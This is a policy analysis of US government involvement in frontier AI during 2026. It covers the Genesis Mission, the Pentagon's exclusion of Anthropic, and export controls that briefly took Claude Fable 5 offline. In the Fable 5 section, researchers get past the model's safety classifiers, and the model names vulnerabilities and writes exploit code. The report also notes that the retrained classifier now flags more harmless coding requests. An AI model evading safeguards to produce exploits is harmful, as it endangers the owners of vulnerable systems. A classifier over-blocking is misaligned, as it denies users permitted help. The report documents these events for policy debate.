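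In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected that China would respond to a huge American project. They argued that the project would be easy to spot and that a rival that feared permanent domination might sabotage it. This is a serious problem for any plan that depends on a large new site, because security against theft does not hide the site from satellites.

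### What the Genesis Mission is for

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He assigned it to the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories that grew out of the bomb programme. The department was to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in one platform, where researchers could train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments.

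The Genesis Mission aims to double American scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, gave more specific targets in Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026): reliable quantum computers by 2028, commercially viable fusion power in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within ten years. In February 2026 the Department of Energy published a list of 26 scientific and technical challenges (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). None of these aims is AGI, and Gil describes the platform as a "scientific instrument" in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026).

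On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Nine days later the Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence for science". The projects are ordinary scientific uses of AI, which the new name makes easy to miss. They include a simulation of a fusion device, a system for managing underground heat reservoirs and a much larger database of RNA structures, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

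### The money and the machines

The mission began with fairly small sums. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the department announced $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, mostly at its own laboratories. By July 2026 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). That is large for a science programme, but Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend as much every two and a half days in 2026.

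The share of the money that is new is also disputed. Critics say the mission's goals are hard to reconcile with the administration's cuts to science agencies, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis. He told Axios that the mission would last only if Congress appropriated more for research and passed a law making it permanent.

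By October 2026 the department had chosen 297 projects. The 12 newest of the larger awards totalled $159 million, about $13 million each. Most of the mission's visible results so far are awards, partnerships and plans for computers, and one year is too short to judge progress towards a ten-year goal.

The computers matter more for the forecast of a government AGI project, because chips that train protein models can also train frontier models. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is to host two AI supercomputers with Nvidia and Oracle. The larger is to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Oak Ridge in Tennessee is to host an AI cluster called Lux and a supercomputer called Discovery, which the department expects in 2028.

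At a typical level of efficiency, 100,000 Blackwell chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's reporting rule, in about two weeks. The government could therefore train a model that would have been at the frontier not long ago. However, the chips would need roughly 200 megawatts, about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for the computers at OpenAI's Abilene site in November 2026. To keep up with the companies, officials would have to stop most of the machine's scientific work and buy several more like it.

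### Who controls Genesis

The government has much more control over Genesis than over any frontier developer. It owns the national laboratories, pays for the research, chooses the challenges and selects the projects. Universities and laboratories do most of the work. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories lead 87, and companies and others lead the remaining 23, according to the Taiwanese report *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐，AI 加速能源與國安科研突破* (TechNews, 2026).

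OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI were among 24 organisations that signed agreements with the department in December 2025. The organisations contribute models, chips or computing services, but the agreements give the department no control over which models they develop or how they train and release them.

Genesis meets most of the criteria in a test for government control, but it is not an AGI project because it builds specialised models. A model trained on RNA structures may predict a molecule's shape better than any person, but it cannot run a company or write a legal brief. Private companies build the general models that could one day become AGI.

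That division could change. The Energy Department has chips, secure laboratories and staff with security clearances, and some of its laboratories design nuclear weapons. A president who wanted a government AGI project would find Genesis a convenient place to start. He would still have to recruit researchers from the frontier developers. These researchers have spent years learning to train frontier models, and they earn far more than federal scientists.

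### Military versions of company models

The Pentagon's plan to adapt commercial models using classified data is the closest documented thing to government frontier training. By April 2026, MIT Technology Review had reported that officials were discussing secure sites where companies would train military versions of their models, according to OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relayed that the Pentagon would train copies of the models and remain the sole owner of the data, and that company employees would see classified material only in rare cases.

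Such training normally adjusts a finished model with extra examples. It uses a small fraction of the computing power of the original training run, and the company has already made the main decisions about the model's design. The government would direct only the last stage and decide how to use its own copy. This gives it more control than buying a standard product, but much less than ordering a new frontier model.

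The plan also conflicts with how intelligence agencies limit leaks, which is by letting people see only the secrets they need. A model trained on all the government's information could reveal one unit's secrets to another. Fortune (2026) quotes the warning that "Compartmentalization goes out the window". Separate models for separate groups would reduce the danger but make it harder to build one system that covers all of the government's information.

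In September 2026, officials described early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It is unclear whether those models were trained on secret data. Breaking Defense (2026) had reported in May that eight companies' AI was cleared for classified networks, but the government can run a finished model on such a network without doing any training itself.

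Two other developments are less like a national project than they sound. The National Security Agency wants access to "all" AI models, but through a voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In October 2026 Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which brings together members from bodies such as the Pentagon and the Federal Trade Commission to coordinate federal policy and consult companies and the public (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). Trump announced no laboratory, budget or training run for it.

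None of this reporting describes an agency training a frontier model from scratch or paying a company to train one for the government. Biden's 2024 security memorandum did order a pilot project on training at frontier scale, but its outcome is unclear.

### Could the government hide an AGI project?

Governments have kept very large projects secret. The original Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most Americans learned of it only after the bombing of Hiroshima. The US government founded its spy satellite agency in 1961 but did not officially acknowledge it until 1992. A project hidden from the public may not be hidden from rivals, though. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb.

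Belfield argues that frontier AI is unusually easy to detect. Training needs huge, expensive sites and a steady supply of advanced chips, and many steps in making those chips depend on only one to three companies. By comparison, each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. He estimates that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts. His argument assumes that progress will keep depending on more computing power. If a new method needed much less, a secret project could be much smaller.

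| Trace | What a separate frontier project would need | What the government could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Hundreds of experienced researchers, most of them now at a few companies | Their assignment, but hardly their departure |
| Chips | Hundreds of thousands, from very few suppliers | The final user, if a cloud company placed the order |
| Power | Hundreds of megawatts or more, with new lines or gas turbines | The purpose of the site, but not the site |
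| Money | Tens of billions of dollars a year | A few billion within an intelligence budget of about $100 billion |

The lack of such traces is strong evidence against a separate federal project on the scale of the leading companies, and against the trillion-dollar effort that Aschenbrenner expects, but only weak evidence against a classified pilot of a few thousand chips. Officials could also hide a larger effort inside a company by paying for part of an existing data centre and giving its researchers security clearances. Outsiders would be most likely to miss this kind of project, because it would require no new building and cause no wave of resignations. It would also fit Aschenbrenner's preference for contracts and joint ventures. It would still be hard to keep secret for long, since hundreds of employees would notice that some colleagues could no longer discuss their work.

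The absence of a visible site does not rule out a future federal campus, because large data centres can be built quickly. The first buildings at Abilene were running about 15 months after construction began. At that speed, a federal campus started in early 2027 could begin work in 2028, inside Aschenbrenner's window, though the security that Harris and Harris want would probably slow it down. If construction has not started by the end of 2027, a government project that meets Aschenbrenner's deadline will almost certainly have to use existing data centres, and private companies own most of the large ones.

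## Defence contracts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government project in private data centres would probably start from contracts, and the Pentagon already has contracts with most of the frontier developers. Until 2026 it bought their models much as other customers do. Then Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the military's use of its Claude models. The Trump administration threatened to force the company to supply the models without those limits, then tried to stop the whole government and every defence contractor from doing business with it.

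### How the military buys frontier models

In June 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office signed an agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes for military and office work. In July it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same ceiling. The Pentagon does not have to spend the full amount, and it initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI. The full $200 million is about 0.25% of what Anthropic raised by selling shares in November 2026, so these agreements pay for very little frontier training. Civilian agencies pay even less. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for a nominal $1.

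*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, explains how Claude reaches a military network. Anthropic trains the model and gives it to the Pentagon or a larger contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test it on prompts that resemble the intended work, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. After that, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which goes through the same tests. The Pentagon therefore controls its own copy almost completely but has no part in the training.

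On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. By then, a company has already made its main decisions about training and release. Trump also set a 120-day deadline for faster purchases in NSPM-11.

In *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, Constantin (2026) reports that a presidential memo in June also barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on without the government's prior approval. Officials can therefore veto changes to models already in military use, but the memo does not let them order a new model or direct a training run. Together, the 2026 directives make the military more dependent on models that companies design and own, while giving those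 companies less say over how the military uses them.

### The two limits

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and after an 18-month review the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Both limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

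In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so obeying the law would not be enough to prevent abuse.

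The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. His objection is reasonable, because a commander in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a vendor's permission. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

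Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits. The Pentagon could have taken that offer, ended the contract and bought from a competitor.

### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. The designation is meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

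Hegseth also said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. This contradicts the other threat, which treats Claude as too dangerous to use.

Only the second threat resembles a government AGI project, and the resemblance is slight. An order to supply the existing model would have changed the terms of use but not Anthropic's research. To get a model built for autonomous weapons, officials would have had to force Anthropic's researchers to train one, and it is doubtful that the Act allows that.

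Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. About an hour later Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have covered Amazon and Google, which hold defence contracts and supply Anthropic with computing power. Losing them would have hurt Anthropic far more than losing a $200 million agreement.

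Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The only analysis behind the decision was a four-page memo Michael wrote the day before. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

| Measure | Threat or order | What took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits | Hegseth threatened it on 24 February | Nothing; no order followed |
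| Civil and criminal consequences for obstructing the phase-out | Trump threatened them on 27 February | No known case |
| A ban on Anthropic's technology in every federal agency | Trump ordered it on 27 February | Agencies began cutting off access that day; Lin blocked the ban on 26 March |
| A ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic | Hegseth ordered it on 27 February | Contractors began reviewing their use of Claude; Lin blocked the ban on 26 March |
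| Exclusion from military systems under a 2010 procurement law | Hegseth ordered it on 3 March | In force for about three weeks; Lin blocked it in March and struck it down in August |
| Exclusion from military systems under a 2018 supply-chain law | Hegseth ordered it on 3 March | In force since March; an appeals court upheld it in September |

The orders harmed Anthropic before they were blocked. The Treasury, the State Department and the agency that oversees nuclear weapons were among the agencies that stopped using Claude or halted work involving it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that all the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

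In court, the Justice Department interpreted the measures much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department's lawyers said that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They also said the designation would not even stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a military system.

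### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, as Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out. Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws that must be challenged in different courts.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most points in the California case. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the 2010 law is about covert sabotage by an adversary and does not cover a company that argues openly over contract terms. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded the president's powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude.

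By then the government no longer argued that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation, and it had conceded that no law supported the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic not to "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. She also pointed out that Michael had kept negotiating and that officials were discussing uses of Anthropic's new Mythos model, which made it hard to believe they feared sabotage. That April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was beginning to use Mythos.

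Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from anyone it liked. She distinguished refusing to do business with a company, which is a use of contractual power, from ordering others to shun it, which is a use of "sovereign power".

The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the 2018 law, was more deferential and refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

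On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "had ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in its systems posed a risk the law covers, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on much the same ground as Lin. In Constantin's account, she read the law as aimed at suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product, and thought its history showed a concern with hostile states.

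The two rulings can both stand for now because they concern different laws, but they are hard to reconcile. Katsas found that Hegseth had stayed within the Constitution, while Lin found that he had violated it twice. They differ partly because Lin was judging a wider set of orders, including a boycott that the government did not try to defend.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's access to civilian agencies and to contractors' other business.

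### How rivals responded

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Sam Altman said it reflected two of OpenAI's principles, no domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. These are close to the limits Anthropic had refused to drop. But OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording on lawful use, and its protections relied heavily on existing law and policy, which Amodei considered inadequate for surveillance. He called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

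A group of employees from Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity. Technology trade associations, whose members feared that the government could treat them the same way without warning, also filed in support. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists 15 briefs for Anthropic at the main stage of the Washington case, including one from 149 former judges and another from Catholic theologians. It lists one for the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

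The Pentagon had no trouble finding other suppliers. By May it had cleared eight companies' AI for classified networks. In September its chief technology officer said about 90% of the classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models. Vincent reported that officials expected to finish by October, a month after the 180-day deadline set in March. Replacing Claude therefore took some effort, but the military did it without compelling any company.

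The outcome might have been different if only one company had been developing frontier models. Hegseth could exclude Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and others sold models that were nearly as good. A government that depended on a single leading company, as in *AI 2027*, could not punish a refusal by switching to another supplier. It would have to accept the company's terms or force the company to change them.

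### Customer or coercer

There is a good case that the state remained a customer. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. It kept training models and choosing what to research, and investors still bought its shares in November. The government appealed Lin's March injunction, but it obeyed the order for more than five months and never asked for an emergency stay. When it had to defend the boycott before a judge, it gave up. It never used the Defense Production Act, the only tool mentioned that could have forced Anthropic to work for the military.

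But ordinary customers cannot tell a supplier's other customers to leave, or threaten it with prosecution for not cooperating. On the second reading, the administration showed it would use the state's powers against a developer without an AGI emergency, over two clauses in a contract that amounted to a tiny share of the company's business. "Peacetime" is not quite accurate, since the appeals judges referred to an active military conflict, but that conflict did not create the dispute. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the April order, in which the same judges name Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation.

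Both readings are partly right, but the second deserves more weight than Anthropic's victories in California suggest. The exclusion under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout the litigation, and the Pentagon used that time to replace Claude. Even if Anthropic wins its rehearing, a court is unlikely to order the military to buy from it again. Other developers have seen that a refusal can lead to exclusion. If the September ruling stands, future defence secretaries will have a precedent for excluding American AI companies they do not trust.

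This coercion did not amount to a government AGI project, and most of it pushed Anthropic away from the state. Officials who wanted to direct frontier research would have little reason to remove a leading developer from classified networks. The exception was Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. He made it 18 months earlier than officials plan to use the act in *AI 2027*, but for the much smaller purpose of changing Anthropic's terms of use.

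Of the four control questions, the dispute came closest to the one about release, since it concerned what a customer may do with a finished model. Anthropic's competitors now give the Pentagon the terms it wanted. The dispute only slightly affected who pays, through lost military revenue and the threat to Anthropic's other sales. Hegseth did not try to acquire the company, direct its research, or stop it from selling Claude to the public. The administration went further in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models.

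## Federal intervention in model releases in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that took the company's two newest models offline for 19 days. Two weeks later OpenAI held back its newest model at the White House's request. Less than a year earlier, Trump's officials had written in the AI Action Plan that release was up to the developer. These two events are the strongest evidence against the view that Washington leaves frontier AI to the companies. But they concern only one of the four control questions, who decides on release, and federal law on that question did not change.

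### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Anthropic itself imposed the first restriction of the year. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release to the public, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. By 2 June it had added another 150 organisations.

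No official had ordered any of this, but Mythos alarmed the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it, as O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). Mythos was a milder version of the frightening demonstration that Aschenbrenner had predicted, because its maker announced the danger before it had harmed anyone.

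The government could already test many frontier models before release, with the developers' consent. CAISI's predecessor signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, but it still had no authority to restrict a model.

### The order Trump dropped and the order he signed

That spring the White House drafted an executive order to set up a more regular process for the testing. In an early outline, it asked for access to new models 90 days before their public release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. Trump was due to sign a version in front of technology executives on 21 May but cancelled the event, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

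David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, became involved shortly before the cancellation. Some people working on the order wanted mandatory tests. Sacks got them to accept a voluntary process, a 30-day limit and a narrower focus on the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. He and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council also pushed for a clause against licensing.

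Trump signed the new version on 2 June without a ceremony. The text, the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
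3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will qualify.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in step 4 end when the trusted partners get the model, although most news reports described the step as 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so a developer that followed every step could wait much longer than a month to release it publicly.

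The clause on licensing is also narrow. It provides only that nothing in that section of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Agencies can still restrict a model under other laws, such as the export controls that Trump's commerce secretary would use ten days later, and a later section preserves all their existing powers. Just Security, a journal of national security law, pointed out that Trump could not have required licences without a statute anyway.

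Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the administration had "belatedly discovered" a need to rebuild what it had dismantled in its first year. His criticism is only partly fair, because Biden required companies only to report information, whereas Trump's process is voluntary but covers the model itself. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute liked the voluntary approach but worried about the NSA director's discretion, which he thought the government could "weaponize" against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

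### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block dangerous requests.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a "jailbreak", a way around these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included foreign employees in its American offices.

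Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The same article cites an anonymous White House official who told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

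Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the evidence as verbal and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It said that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could produce the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the directive did not keep this ability from China. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter.

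The government never published its evidence. Its best argument is probably that Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. If one prompt got past the classifiers to something harmless, officials had some reason to fear that another would reach something dangerous. Anthropic admits that it probably cannot make any model immune to jailbreaks. But officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of its hacking abilities.

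The controls ended in stages. On 26 June, in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, Lutnick let approved organisations listed in an annex use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign staff. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the safeguards, Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

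Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these two models and future ones, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick wrote that he could bring the controls back if the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and a large allocation of computing power for government tests and research. Such cooperation was voluntary under Trump's order, but Anthropic made these promises while its main product was off the market.

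### Is using a model an export?

Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department cited a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

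The legal difficulty is that nothing obvious left the country. A user in Toronto types a prompt and reads the reply, while the model weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. A bill in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The letter's reach is also a problem, because the regulation is about military intelligence in certain hostile countries and Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including Canadians.

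Commerce could answer that access lets a rival copy the model through *distillation*, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak because of how the export rules treat ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

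Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the letter a week later, which gave the court much less reason to rule, and the outcome of the suit is unclear. Anthropic, which had taken the Pentagon to court in March, negotiated this time. A lawsuit can take months, and a frontier model may be the best on the market for only a few months. An official with a doubtful legal theory can therefore get most of what he wants before a judge hears the case.

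### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the Fable controls came into force. The White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

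The limited launch began on 26 June. OpenAI sent the government the names of possible customers, officials gave feedback, and only customers they had cleared got access, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said this should not become the long-term default. Under OpenAI's own safety policy, Sol, the strongest version of the model, had not reached the critical level for hacking. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch that day, so the government caused the delay, whatever the delay's legal status.

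CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the administration gave OpenAI a "green light", according to Axios' *Scoop*. GPT-5.6 was due to reach the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

A White House official objected to that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release rest entirely with the companies. That is correct as a statement of law, but a week earlier Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The White House also had a reason to avoid the word "permission", because if it had said permission was required, it would have had to name the law requiring it.

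### A licence in all but name

By the end of June, critics on the left and right had concluded that the country had a licensing system that no one had enacted. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, described the June order as involuntary preapproval in practice. Dean Ball, who used to advise Trump on AI, called the system "informal" and complained that it had no consistent rules.

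*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the argument most fully. It accepts that no single step amounts to a licence and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it argues that the request OpenAI received carried an implied threat, because it came two weeks after Anthropic had lost its best product. It also warns that a president could secretly favour his own party by making its national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and excluding the other party's.

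OpenAI may have cooperated even without the threat, since Axios' source said it had been working with officials on the release since before the Fable letter. A company whose model had helped cripple a bank would also want to be able to say that the government had checked it. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered, but the threat must have mattered somewhat, since OpenAI would have known about both the letter and Hegseth's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

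Unlike a real licensing system, an informal one gives companies no published standard to meet, no deadline for an answer and no appeal. But companies also have no duty to submit a model, and the government has to notice each one and put pressure on its maker. The Atlantic Council proposes requiring officials to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before they suspend a public model, and to send it to Congress within 48 hours. Emergency orders would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence. The Council concedes that the government might still have suspended Fable 5 under those rules. It also warns that companies may stop reporting problems to CAISI if doing so can lead to a ban.

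In its June statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework is for testing AI models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Agencies had until 1 August to finish it, and an official confirmed on 3 August that it was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House invited AI companies to discuss it the next day but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

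The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether companies could still share them with foreign governments. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to score below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities worried the NSA most. But these reasons do not justify hiding the procedure, such as how long a review takes or how a company can contest the result.

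Secrecy also favours the largest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had shown them the framework but had largely left out open-source developers. These developers arguably need the rules most, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in an evening.

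Because the framework is secret, it is unclear how agencies reviewed the models that companies released in the autumn, or whether any developer gave the agencies the full 30 days. The government may have delayed other models without public knowledge, or it may have cleared them all without objection.

### Rogue agents and the September accord

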